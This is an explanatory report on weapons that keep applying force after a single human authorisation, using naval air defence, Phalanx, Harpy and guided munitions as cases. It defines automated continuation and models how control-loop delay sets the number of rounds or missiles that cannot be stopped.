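# Weapons that continue an engagement without fresh human confirmation: delay, stopping and safety

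## How an engagement runs and where a person can intervene

Some weapons keep using force without a further human decision once a person has permitted them to use it. A ship's defensive gun may fire a second burst at a missile if the first fails to destroy it, then turn to another missile. A drone may circle over a battlefield for hours and dive on a target that nobody had seen when it took off. Militaries build weapons this way mainly because some attacks arrive faster than people can respond. But such a weapon also keeps firing when it has the wrong target, and somebody then has to notice the mistake and stop the weapon before it does much more harm.

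Public debate usually calls these weapons "autonomous weapons". The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Continued force is a somewhat different matter, because it can occur even when a person carefully chose the weapon's first target.

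An engagement is the whole sequence from detecting a target to the end of the force used against it. In air defence at sea, for example, US destroyers in the Red Sea went through this sequence many times from October 2023, against missiles and drones that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, fired at shipping. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for the manuals that describe a ship's combat system, gives the official order of the steps: detection and entry, tracking and identification, threat evaluation and pairing a threat with a weapon, then engagement and its assessment. The specification uses "engagement" only for the shooting. The wider sense is more useful for thinking about safety because several chances to prevent a mistake come before anyone fires.

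### A missile approaches a destroyer

The key people in an engagement work in the ship's combat information center. According to Ziezulewicz (2025), in *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*, 10 to 20 sailors are there at any time, under a tactical action officer. They use Aegis, a computerised combat system built around a powerful radar. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*, the radar can search, track more than 100 targets and guide the ship's missiles at the same time.

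An engagement begins when radar detects the target. In Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, told a CBS television crew in early 2024 that he could see an incoming ballistic missile "anywhere from one to two minutes out". Vice Admiral Brad Cooper gave the missile's speed as about 3,000 miles an hour in the same transcript. At that speed it covers 50 miles a minute, so the crew first sees it when it is about 50 to 100 miles away.

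A person can do little at the instant of detection, but the crew has already influenced what the radar detects by adjusting it to local conditions. Sand and heat over the Red Sea produce false returns. A former destroyer commander told Ziezulewicz that long streaks appear on the screen, look like something racing at the ship at 780 knots, and then vanish. He warned that sailors who clear these false returns all day "could end up dropping a missile" as well.

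Next the computer joins successive radar returns into a track, a numbered record of one object's position, course and speed. This takes seconds, and the computer then updates the track continuously. Crews check the tracks because the radar or the sailors can swap two of them when a drone and a friendly jet lie on the same bearing at the same range. They learn to "hook and look", which means selecting a track, interrogating it, verifying it, and repeating the check. The former commander called this hard with a couple of aircraft and very, very hard with fifteen aircraft plus missiles and drones.

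Identification takes from a moment to several minutes. A ballistic missile climbing out of Yemen is recognizable by its speed and origin. Drones fly much like aircraft, and an officer serving at the time told Ziezulewicz that the two are hard to tell apart. The ships of a group share their labels over a data link, and one ship can force a label onto a track even if another ship's crew disagrees. So a wrong label may reach people who never examined the original evidence, and anyone who later approves fire at a "hostile" track is relying on that label.

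The next step is authorisation, a person's decision that permits force to begin. The combat system ranks the threats and matches each to a weapon, and the captain, or an officer acting for the captain, approves or refuses. Cooper and Smith both say this decision takes 9 to 15 seconds. The rest of the one or two minutes goes to the earlier steps and the interceptor's flight. Task & Purpose gave a similar account of another destroyer, USS Carney, whose crew had seconds to detect a missile and decide how to engage it. If the system is waiting for an order at this step and nobody gives one, it does not fire, which may not be true of the later steps.

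Firing follows within seconds, and the interceptor may take about ten seconds to a minute to reach its target, depending on the range. The radar guides it during the flight. The crew can hold back the next missile, but they can control one already in the air only as far as its design allows. The Navy has a call for suspected friendly fire, "Bittersweet". *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) recounts a case in which commanders saw the danger too late for the call to prevent the loss of an American jet.

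Last, a person or the system has to judge whether the shot worked. If the target's track breaks up or disappears, the engagement can end. If the target keeps coming, the ship fires again, provided enough distance remains. The assessment takes a few seconds, and with long-range missiles a person can make it and order the second shot.

The crew has much less time to intervene once a missile gets close to the ship. According to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, destroyers had been stopping the Houthis' cruise missiles at eight miles or more, until one came within a mile of USS Gravely in January 2024. The ship shot it down with its Phalanx, an automated gun built for close-range defense. A missile flying just under the speed of sound covers that last mile in about five seconds. The U.S. Navy says Phalanx automatically performs search, detection, evaluation, tracking,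 engagement and kill assessment. An older fact sheet, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, adds "cease fire" to the list of automatic functions. The gun can therefore fire, assess the result, and either fire again or stop without input from the crew.

### What happens when the person stays silent

Writers on these weapons usually sort them by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, defined the three phrases by what the machine does next, which suggests telling them apart by asking what the machine does if the person says nothing.

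With a human in the loop, the weapon performs a task and then waits for a person's approval before continuing. With a human on the loop, it continues unless the person acts to halt it. With the human out of the loop, the person cannot observe the weapon and correct it in time, so their input makes no difference.

Supervision depends on whether a person can intervene in time. Scharre gives the example of a thermostat, which runs fully autonomously while its owner is out. Connecting it to a phone makes it a supervised machine, but only while the owner is looking and can change the setting. He also argues that handing the steering wheel of a self-driving car to an inattentive passenger at highway speed in dense traffic gives "merely the illusion of control". A sailor with a stop button, a confusing screen and only five seconds to act may in practice be out of the loop, even if the manual describes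 the sailor as on it.

The test also doesn't specify the size of a "task", so a weapon that waits for approval after each task might wait after every burst, after every target, or after a whole raid. The U.S. Department of Defense counts a weapon as semi-autonomous (its term for a human in the loop) if it engages only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and its examples of a group include a particular formation of enemy tanks. One approval can therefore cover a dozen tanks, and a human still counts as in the loop even though nobody makes a decision between the first tank and the twelfth. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* said in July 2026 that people routinely conflate the official categories, which is unsurprising given how broad they are.

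The same system can also fit different labels, depending on its mode. A Navy training text, *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, describes both an automatic and a manual mode for using the Phalanx gun against aircraft and missiles. Defense Industry Daily describes a similar choice in the Ship Self-Defense System, software that combines a ship's sensors into one picture of the threats. It either recommends a sequence of actions to the crew or, in automatic mode, activates jamming, decoys and weapons itself. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* includes manual, semiautomatic and automatic forms of even the single step of assigning a weapon to a threat.

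Automatic mode still relies on human judgement, but people exercise it earlier. Before any missile appears, crews enter rules that select and adjust the system's automated reactions, which the Navy calls doctrine. Someone also chooses when to switch the mode on. The crew gives up the chance to judge each target as it appears, and a ship may do this for its gun but not for its long-range missiles.

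### Five kinds of weapon

Close-in guns such as Phalanx are a ship's last layer of defence. The US Army also uses Phalanx on land against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, according to *Last line of defense*, a page by its manufacturer, RTX. The gun cannot roam in search of targets, and operators are always present to take over, according to Klare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* (2019).

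An interceptor missile targets one incoming aircraft or missile and is destroyed in the attempt, so continuing the engagement means launching another. By early 2024 the US Navy had fired about 100 of its Standard missiles in the Red Sea, at up to $4 million each.

An active protection system defends a tank roughly as the close-in gun defends a ship. Small radars on the vehicle detect an approaching rocket or missile, and a launcher fires a charge that destroys it a short distance away. The engagement can take a fraction of a second, so the crew's main decision is whether to have the system switched on.

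Loitering munitions fly over an area until they find something to attack, then dive into it and explode. Klare writes that Israel's Harpy can search for enemy radars for several hours. Scharre contrasts it with HARM, an American missile that homes in on a radar and keeps a human in the loop. Harpy strikes only once, but it may still be searching after the situation that justified its launch has changed.

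A remotely piloted drone is an aircraft whose crew controls it and its weapons from elsewhere over a radio or satellite link. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) gives it as an example of a semi-autonomous weapon. That description fits while the link is working, but Klare raises the possibility of drones with orders to fire at their own discretion once they lose contact.

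### Starting, continuing and stopping

"Human control" over an engagement can mean any of three powers, and people who use the phrase often mean only one of them. The first is the power to start the engagement, which is authorisation. The second is the power to let the weapon continue, so that it needs new approval before it applies more force. The third is the power to stop force that is already under way.

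Which of these remain with people depends on the weapon. A drone crew with a good link has all three. A destroyer captain firing interceptor missiles one at a time decides on each shot but may have little control over a missile in flight. With Phalanx in automatic mode, the captain enables the mode and an operator can stop the gun, but nobody has to approve the next burst or target. People who launch a weapon like Harpy, which Scharre classes as fully autonomous, may have no control after launch.

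If a gun fires for four seconds and the operator does nothing, he may have judged the fire correct, or he may be puzzled, looking at another screen or reaching for the switch. The gun behaves identically in every case, so its continued firing is no evidence that anyone approved of it. Approval can be distinguished from a failure to intervene only if the weapon must wait for an answer before continuing. The US directive at least reflects this difference by requiring a system that cannot finish within the intended time and area either to terminate the engagement or to "obtain additional operator input before continuing".

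The difference also affects how much damage a mistake can do. Scharre concedes that a supervisor, whether in the loop or on it, may learn of a failure only after it has happened, and he values the human chiefly as a fail-safe who limits the damage. If the weapon has to wait for approval, the damage from a bad decision ends with the task that the person approved, however slowly that person thinks; otherwise it grows until a stop command takes effect. In Scharre's most extreme case, the weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

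Requiring every weapon to wait for a second approval could endanger a ship that relies on a gun to stop missiles. If the gun waits when a missile is five seconds away, the ship and everyone aboard may be lost, which is why navies gave it an automatic mode. This leaves open whether a weapon can be safe if it can continue without approval and the means of stopping it is slow or unreliable.

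## What counts as continuing force without fresh confirmation

A definition of continuing force without fresh confirmation has to start from what the person decided. A gun that fires a second burst by itself and a missile that flies on for another minute both do harm after the last human decision. If that were enough to meet the definition, nearly every weapon since the bow would meet it, and the phrase would be useless for judging safety.

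Automated continuation is further force that a system applies after the authorised step, without fresh confirmation. The authorised step is whatever a person permitted, such as one burst, one missile at one track, or the use of an automatic mode. Fresh confirmation is a new human decision, based on current information, to let force continue. An officer who approves a second shot from a ten-minute-old picture has not given fresh confirmation, because the new decision relies on outdated information.

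The step also needs an end, because if "defend the ship" were a single step, a gun could fire all day without going beyond it. A workable rule is that the step ends when the system's later judgement, rather than the person's earlier one, determines whether more force follows or what it hits. Under this rule, a missile homing on the aircraft that a pilot chose is still within the step, but a gun that fires again because its computer has classed the aircraft as still flying is beyond it.

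Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, makes a related distinction in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). A person using a semi-autonomous weapon chooses the target or group before activating the weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the target after a person activates it. A sailor who turns on an automatic mode has therefore decided about a kind of object for as long as the mode stays on, rather than about one object, as when firing at a single track.

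### Four ways force can continue

The simplest case is more fire at the same target. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15*, a fact sheet on Phalanx, gives the gun's rate against missiles and aircraft as 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second. If a person approves fire at a missile and the gun keeps shooting while the missile flies on, the approval still covers what the target is and why the ship is shooting at it. Only the belief that the target is still dangerous may be out of date. A second or two hardly matters with a missile, but the current version of Phalanx can also fire at small boats, and the delay could matter if a boat has turned away.

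When a system pauses to assess a target before firing again, it adds a machine judgement to the engagement. It examines the radar return, judges that the target has survived and shoots again. The original approval still covers that target, but firing again depends on the assessment being right. If the radar is now following debris, or swapped the target's track with that of a friendly aircraft during the pause, the weapon is about to hit something the approval does not cover.

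A weapon may also move to another target in the same authorised group. One example is the CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It glides over a group of vehicles and releases 40 small munitions, each of which uses laser and infrared sensors to find and attack an armoured vehicle. One bomb can cover an area of 1,500 by 500 feet. A person approves the attack on the group, but nobody chooses which vehicle each munition hits. The U.S. Department of Defense requires the group to be discrete, so a general class of targets, or a particular model of tank, does not qualify. A weapon that attacks any tank of a certain model, wherever it finds one, is selecting new targets.

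Continuing after the link to the operator is lost differs from the other forms because the force itself may not change. For example, a drone may dive on the same truck that the pilot picked. The approval still covers that attack, but it was given on the assumption that the pilot could call the attack off, and now the pilot can't. A drone without a link might also fire again or look for another truck, which would combine this form with the others.

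### Weapons that a person has to keep guiding

Some weapons need a person's continuing effort to carry out an attack. The gunner of a typical wire-guided anti-tank missile keeps a sight on the target while the launcher measures how far the missile has strayed from the line of sight and sends corrections through a wire. A laser-guided missile homes in on the spot of light from a laser that someone keeps pointed at the target. If the gunner stops aiming or the laser is switched off, the missile loses its guidance to the target.

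This makes guidance depend on the gunner's continuing consent. The gunner can end the attack by ceasing to guide the munition, without having to send a stop command or rely on one arriving. A Phalanx in automatic mode, by contrast, continues to engage unless someone intervenes. The US directive on autonomy excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, and gives laser-guided and wire-guided munitions as examples.

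A fire-and-forget missile homes in on its target by itself, so the person who launched it can turn away. Work traces this kind of weapon to Fido, an American torpedo that began hunting German submarines by sound in 1943, and to the heat-seeking AIM-9 missile, which first saw combat in 1958. The crew controls such a weapon almost entirely by choosing where and when to launch it. The directive therefore relies on tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's "acquisition basket", the region it can search when it switches on.

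Work, unlike the directive, lists laser-guided weapons as fire-and-forget. They may differ because they describe different people's roles. A pilot can drop a laser-guided bomb and leave, while a soldier on the ground has to keep the laser on the target.

A weapon that needs continuous guidance has human consent built in only if the attack fails when a person stops acting. In some cases a machine maintains the guidance instead. Some of the Standard missiles that US destroyers fire need a radar on the ship to illuminate the target during the last part of the flight, but the Aegis system points that radar. Many aircraft can likewise keep a laser on a moving vehicle automatically once the crew has locked on to it.

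A missile that needs continuous guidance still lands somewhere if the gunner stops guiding it. If it is travelling at 200 metres a second and the gunner stops one second before impact, it has 200 metres left to fly and will probably come down near the target anyway. With more time, the gunner may be able to steer it into open ground, if there is any. If the gunner is shot and stops guiding, the missile is still live and nobody has chosen where it falls. Holding a sight steady on a moving tank also takes concentration, so a gunner may keep guiding without reconsidering whether the tank is the right target. Continuous guidance works as fresh confirmation only while the gunner can see the target well enough to reconsider the attack.

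### The definition applied to real systems

Whether Phalanx counts depends on its mode. In manual mode, the computer identifies a threat and shows a "recommend fire" signal, and the operator fires. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that a person normally controls the gun directly and switches to automatic when more threats arrive than a person could track and engage. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, counts switching to automatic as the tactical human judgement.

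After the switch to automatic mode, the gun goes from one missile to the next by itself. It fires at any object that meets the computer's criteria, rather than only at a discrete group that someone has selected and authorised, so even the first round at each missile is fired without a human decision about that missile. If the operator doesn't intervene, the gun can keep firing until it runs out of ammunition. The magazine holds 1,550 rounds, enough for about 21 seconds of continuous fire at the higher rate.

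Aegis and the US Army's land-based air and missile defence system, Patriot, have automatic modes for a similar reason. Work says that these modes exist for large raids that would overwhelm human operators, and that crews can quickly take back control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, groups both systems with Phalanx and Harpy as weapons that can, under defined conditions, engage without a person pulling the trigger for each shot.

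In outline, the computer compares each track with the crew's preset rules, assigns an interceptor to any track that meets them, and launches. The system could wait for a person's approval before each launch, but automatic mode removes that wait. The interceptors also fly much farther than Phalanx's shells, so a mistake can endanger aircraft far from the attack. Public descriptions are less clear about whether either system, in automatic mode, fires again by itself at a target that survived.

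An active protection system on a tank leaves people even less time to intervene. It usually has no time for a second attempt at the same rocket, but once the crew has switched it on, it continues to defend against later ones without fresh confirmation. The US directive calls a weapon operator-supervised if people can intervene before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". Nobody can intervene during an interception that lasts a fraction of a second, but the crew can switch the system off before the next one. Whether this meets the directive's definition depends on how much harm one interception can do, for example to infantry walking beside the tank.

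Harpy is an awkward case because it strikes only once. If automated continuation required an earlier shot, the definition would exclude Harpy, even though it can attack hours after it was authorised. Counting continuation from the authorised step includes it. Scharre treats launching a Harpy as equivalent to a decision to use lethal force, although the operators cannot know which radar it will destroy. They have approved attacks on radars in an area, and the weapon's search then determines which radar it hits, if any. The operators can surely still decline to launch more.

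Drones with automated terminal guidance are closer to the fire-and-forget missile. The pilot picks a target on the video link, then software tracks it in the camera image and steers the drone over the last stretch. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) cites a "Last Mile module" from the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones, which advertises that the module keeps targeting precise when communication fails or the target moves. The paper also describes Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile that can reportedly lock on to fixed targets without its operator in an emergency. Its makers trained the software on more than 800,000 images, which Wood and colleagues calculate is equivalent to less than ten hours of film.

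They think the main problem with such systems is reliability, which seems right for a drone that stays on the pilot's target. If the target is a truck that disappears behind smoke, a drone that flies on to the truck's last position is finishing the attack the pilot approved. But if the drone searches and locks on to a similar truck on the same road, it has selected a new target that the approval doesn't cover. The manufacturer's description fits either design.

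### Three hard cases

Phalanx fires 100 rounds in about 1.3 seconds, too fast for anyone to make a separate decision about each round. If the operator or the design fixed the burst at 100 rounds before it began, the burst is one act, and the authorised step ends with the last round. If the gun instead keeps firing for as long as its radar shows a target, software controls throughout the burst whether firing continues, and the later rounds count as continuation. The two guns might look the same to an observer, but if the radar is wrong, the fixed burst still stops at 100 rounds, while the other may not stop until the magazine is empty.

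A salvo against 20 incoming missiles is 20 engagements, one for each target, but it may need only one authorisation. An officer who looks at 20 tracks, judges them hostile and approves fire at all of them has selected a discrete group, much like the "particular flight of enemy aircraft" in the US definition. That approval does not cover a twenty-first missile that appears a minute later, however similar it looks, or an airliner that strays into the same airspace. An officer who merely enables a mode that attacks anything with a certain speed and heading has not selected a group at all. A useful check is whether anybody could have said, at the moment of approval, which objects were included.

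The last case is a target that moves next to civilians after a person has confirmed it. Someone who approves a strike on a rocket launcher judges both that it is an enemy launcher and that the harm around it would be acceptable. If the launcher then parks beside a crowded market, it is still an enemy launcher, but the judgement about harm no longer applies because it was made about a different place. The US directive's definition of an unintended engagement includes unacceptable collateral damage, so a strike can be an unintended engagement even if the weapon hits the object its operator chose.

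The confirmation therefore doesn't cover the launcher's new location, unless the person had considered that the launcher might go there and approved the strike anyway. Such a move is more likely the longer the weapon can fly. A truck at 30 miles an hour covers just over two miles in the four and a half minutes that HARM can fly, and 75 miles in Harpy's two and a half hours. Scharre adds that an operator who fires HARM at a known radar can consider whether the radar is in a city, whereas an operator launching Harpy can judge only the general area. Harpy can't check for people nearby itself, because its seeker detects radar signals, which don't show who is standing beside the antenna.

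### Does every bullet continue without confirmation?

A critic can object that this distinction is artificial, because every bullet continues without confirmation once somebody has fired it. Horowitz makes the strongest version of this objection, arguing that talk of humans in or on the loop wrongly implies a continuous oversight that even conventional weapons lack. He imagines a future air-to-air missile that uses AI to recognise its target. A commander authorises force, an operator launches the missile, and nobody can overrule it afterwards. The same is true of the AIM-120, a radar-guided missile already in service, and the new missile differs only in having a smarter seeker. Horowitz thinks it matters most that an accountable person made an informed judgement before launch.

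No sharp physical boundary separates a bullet from a drone, but a person's decision to fire is a good guide to what the weapon will do only while conditions remain similar to those in which they made it. A bullet flies for a second or so, along one line, towards whatever the shooter aimed at. If a weapon operates for longer, the decision becomes more out of date, and if it can reach farther, more wrong objects are within range. If it can also select new targets, it can attack something the person never considered. Scharre similarly argues that if the same fault made both HARM and Harpy mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, Harpy would be more likely to find one, because it searches longer and over a wider area.

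The Pentagon has treated these factors as decisive. Work describes LOCAAS, a small American weapon that could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers. Its tests succeeded, but the department never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially if the search covered more ground or took longer. Long duration alone need not be so dangerous. The CAPTOR mine, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, lay anchored to the deep ocean floor until its sonar detected a hostile submarine, then released a torpedo. Work considers its risk extremely low because the mine did not attack surface ships, there were no civilians underwater, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

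Horowitz's examples differ in the same respects. Besides the missile, he describes a future uncrewed aircraft that a commander authorises to attack enemy bombers in a war zone. The aircraft launches missiles at the bombers as it identifies them. The missile in the first example makes one attack soon after launch, while the aircraft may make several, at times and places the commander didn't know when approving the mission. Both cases have an equally accountable commander, so accountability can't be what makes the aircraft harder to keep safe.

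His objection is stronger against treating continuation as a measure of danger. An unguided bomb makes no judgements after release, but Work notes that half of the American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from their targets. A weapon that corrects its own course can do far less unintended harm.

Some weapons switch from finishing an attack to selecting a target during a single flight. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s and never used in combat, flew to where the launching crew expected an enemy ship to be. If it found nothing there, it searched the area that the ship could have reached since launch. The longer the missile had flown, the larger that area was and the more likely it was to contain somebody else's ship.

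## How delay sets the amount of force that cannot be stopped

If an automatic gun starts firing at the wrong aircraft, the number of rounds it fires depends on its rate of fire, its remaining ammunition and how long somebody takes to stop it. Control-loop latency (T) is the time between a change in the world and the resulting change in the weapon's behaviour. The overrun is the force the weapon delivers after it should have stopped.

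T is the sum of seven delays. A sensor has to register the change, and a computer has to process the measurement. The result travels to an operator, who has to notice that something is wrong and decide what to do. The operator's command then travels back to the weapon, whose moving parts take time to stop.

### Where the seconds go

Sensing and processing times depend on the equipment. A video camera that takes 25 pictures a second registers a change within 0.04 seconds, but a radar that sweeps past an object once every two seconds may register one almost two seconds late. On a warship, forming a track of a new object adds a few seconds.

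If the operator is on the same ship as the weapon, the signal delay between them is negligible. A drone pilot on another continent usually works through a satellite. Geostationary satellites stay 35,786 kilometres above one point on the equator, and a radio signal takes about 0.24 seconds to travel up to one and back down. Barua (2026), in *Latency-Constrained UAV Operations over SATCOM*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, puts the round trip at 0.54 to 0.75 seconds, including 0.015 to 0.15 seconds of processing on the satellite and on the ground. The round trip takes 0.025 to 0.14 seconds through a satellite in low orbit, and 0.005 to 0.02 seconds over a 5G phone network where there is coverage.

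Thirtyacre, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, gives a delay of 0.25 to 1 second in each direction, over a path that also includes ground networks. Low-orbit satellites could shorten this. In December 2022 the US Air National Guard and the manufacturer General Atomics flew an MQ-9A, a large drone, with a low-orbit control link. Early testing indicated a significantly shorter delay, according to SatNews' *GA-ASI flight tests LEO SATCOM on MQ-9A* (2023).

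The supervisor's reaction usually adds more delay than the communications link. Much of the evidence on supervisors' reactions comes from cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on this handover. In one collection of 520 cases, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to make their first deliberate input, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A minority of drivers also needed much longer than the average.

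Regaining control can take longer than making an input. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* divided the handover into two parts. Drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and press a button, then another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the car. In the slowest case, regaining control took 21.2 seconds. This second delay can probably be ignored if an operator only has to press a stop button, but it must be counted if the operator has to steer a weapon away from something.

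Barua assumes that a trained drone pilot needs only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to perceive something and act. That may suit a pilot who is already steering, but a supervisor first has to work out that intervention is necessary. Using a reaction time of a quarter of a second, Barua calculates that a drone flying at 10 metres a second, with 30 metres of clear space, can tolerate a link delay of 2.75 seconds. If the person needs 2.72 seconds to react, the tolerable delay falls to 0.28 seconds, which rules out a geostationary satellite link.

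Even the driving figures may be optimistic for weapons, because the drivers had an alarm to prompt them. A gun's operator may get no alarm if the fault is in the computer that would raise it. Scharre collects accidents in which people knew that something was wrong but not what. The crew of Apollo 13 and their ground controllers needed 17 minutes to find the source of the strange instrument readings. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another had stuck open.

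He also recounts a case from the 1999 Kosovo air war, in which an American crew was using an infrared camera in a bomb's nose to steer it toward a suspected radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the weapons officer announced that he was ditching the bomb in a field. The crew was watching closely and had direct control, but noticing and deciding still took up to nine seconds.

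The last delay is the time the gun takes to stop. According to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, early Phalanx guns take up to half a second to spin up to full speed, and later ones take much less. Stopping may take about as long, though this is a guess. Adding 0.2 seconds for sensing and processing, 0.6 for a satellite round trip, 2.7 for the person and 0.5 for the gun gives a T of 4 seconds. That is a reasonable assumption if the supervisor gets a clear alarm, but it is probably too short otherwise.

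### How many rounds the gun fires

Suppose a gun fires r rounds a second and has M rounds left at the moment it should stop. It fires rT rounds during the delay unless it runs out first, so the overrun is:

N = min(M, rT)

"Min" means the smaller of the two quantities. If Phalanx fires 75 rounds a second from a full magazine of 1,550, an assumed delay of 4 seconds gives an overrun of 300 rounds. The gun also has a lower rate of 3,000 rounds a minute (50 a second), according to its maker's brochure, General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems' *PHALANX Close In Weapon System* (2024). At that rate the overrun is 200 rounds.

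If nobody stops it, the gun runs out of ammunition after about 21 seconds at the higher rate. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* describes a full magazine as enough for several engagement sequences, so the gun would not normally fire it all at once. According to NavWeaps, the first version could fire continuously or in bursts of 60 or 100 rounds, and later versions match burst length to the type of target. A gun that fired 100 rounds, paused for two seconds to assess the target and fired again would fire about 150 rounds in the 4 seconds. The figure of 300 is therefore a maximum that assumes the gun fires without a break.

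The formula also gives the effect of each change in delay. Replacing a geostationary link with a low-orbit one would save roughly half a second, or about 40 rounds. If the supervisor took 7 seconds rather than 2.7, the gun would fire more than 300 additional rounds. In the slowest driving study, people took an average of 19.79 seconds, long enough for the gun to fire 1,484 of its 1,550 rounds. Delay beyond 21 seconds makes no difference because the gun has run out of ammunition by then.

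Shells already in the air keep flying after the gun stops. One type of shell used by the land-based Phalanx takes 3.69 seconds to travel 2,000 metres. At 75 rounds a second, a gun firing at that range would have about 277 of them in the air at any moment. With the 300 rounds fired during the delay, about 577 rounds have yet to arrive when the mistake begins. The land version's shells destroy themselves in flight, which reduces the danger to people underneath but doesn't protect a friendly aircraft in their path.

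### Missiles in flight and many weapons at once

With missiles, most of the force that cannot be stopped may already be in the air when the launcher should stop. For example, a launcher that fires every 2 seconds at targets 20 seconds away, with no way to abort a missile in flight, has up to 10 missiles in the air at that moment. If the stop command takes 4 seconds to work, the launcher fires two more, so up to 12 missiles still arrive. A faster link or a more alert operator could prevent only those last two.

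An in-flight abort reduces the number of missiles that cannot be stopped more than a faster stop command does. Suppose the same 4-second delay applies to an abort signal and that a missile can turn away safely until 3 seconds before impact, about when the crew over Kosovo ditched its bomb. Only the three or four missiles due to land within the first 7 seconds would get through, instead of 12. However, the abort signal has to reach every missile, and there has to be somewhere harmless for each one to go.

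When the same error affects several weapons, their overruns add up. Ten Phalanx guns firing continuously would fire 3,000 rounds if a single command stopped them all after 4 seconds. If one operator had to stop them one by one, taking 4 seconds for the first and 2 more for each of the others, they would fire 9,650 rounds, and the last gun would run out of ammunition before the operator reached it. A supervisor who can handle one gun may therefore be much too slow with ten, even though each gun responds just as quickly to a command.

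Single-use weapons have a simpler limit, since a hundred Harpies can hit at most a hundred wrong targets. Operators who discover a fault can hold back the weapons they haven't launched, but Scharre notes that they may be unable to recall those already flying.

Adding up one side's weapons may also underestimate the total if an enemy's automatic weapons respond to them. Scharre compares this with the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent within minutes. Researchers still dispute what started it, but trading programs that reacted to each other faster than people could follow at least made it worse. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre described the danger of a "flash war" and said that war has no comparable way to pause.

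The comparison has limits. Trading programs can all act on the same market within milliseconds, whereas missiles take time to arrive and launchers run out. Scharre also said that automated air defence modes have existed since at least the 1980s but have rarely been used in conflicts, so there is little evidence of how two opposing systems would interact. If they did set off each other's fire, one side's stop command would halt only its own fire, and its commanders might hesitate to give it while the enemy was still shooting.

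### Old information and overcorrection

Delay can also cause harm when a weapon fires only one shot. A vehicle moving at 20 metres a second is 60 metres from its last reported position after 3 seconds. A shell aimed at the old position would probably miss it and might hit something else. The risk from stale information depends on the time between observing the target and firing, rather than on how long a stop command takes to work. A gun with its own radar may aim with information a fraction of a second old even though its operator needs 4 seconds to stop it.

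A computer can reduce the error by predicting where the target will be. The prediction may be nearly perfect if the vehicle keeps its speed and direction, but it is 18 metres out if the vehicle brakes at 4 metres per second squared throughout the 3 seconds. Homing weapons can correct that remaining error. Neither technique updates a person's judgement about what is near the target, which may move from an empty road to a bus stop within 60 metres.

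When a person or computer makes repeated corrections using old information, the corrections can become the problem. Suppose x is the error in a weapon's aim and the controller reduces it at a rate proportional to the error it sees. The constant k sets how strongly it corrects. If what it sees is τ seconds old, the error changes according to:

dx/dt = -k x(t - τ)

With no delay, the error shrinks smoothly towards zero. With a delay, the controller keeps correcting for an error it has already removed, so the aim can overshoot to the other side. The controller then detects the overshoot late and overcorrects again. A steady starting error still dies away without overshoot if kτ is below about 0.37. Between 0.37 and π/2 (about 1.57), the aim swings from side to side but eventually settles. Above π/2, each swing is larger than the last.

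The delay reaches its limit when the swings stay the same size. Such a swing has the form x = cos(ωt), where ω sets how fast it goes back and forth, and its rate of change is -ω sin(ωt). The delayed correction is -k cos(ωt - ωτ). If the delay is a quarter of a cycle, so that ωτ = π/2, the correction becomes -k sin(ωt). This equals the rate of change when ω = k, so the limit is kτ = π/2. With k at 1 per second, the longest delay the controller can handle is 1.57 seconds. With a stronger correction, k at 3 per second, it is only 0.52 seconds, slightly less than Barua's shortest round trip through a geostationary satellite.

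Milliman's *UAVs test crash in simulator during latency testing in latency testing* describes US Navy tests that added delay to simulated landings of two drones, the Pioneer and the Predator, to find how much delay made operators lose control. One operator, David Lampe, said, "I make my input but it doesn't respond, so I input more". The inputs then took effect together, he overcorrected the other way, and the simulated aircraft crashed. In a crewed fighter, the pilot perceives the result of moving the controls in less than a tenth of a second.

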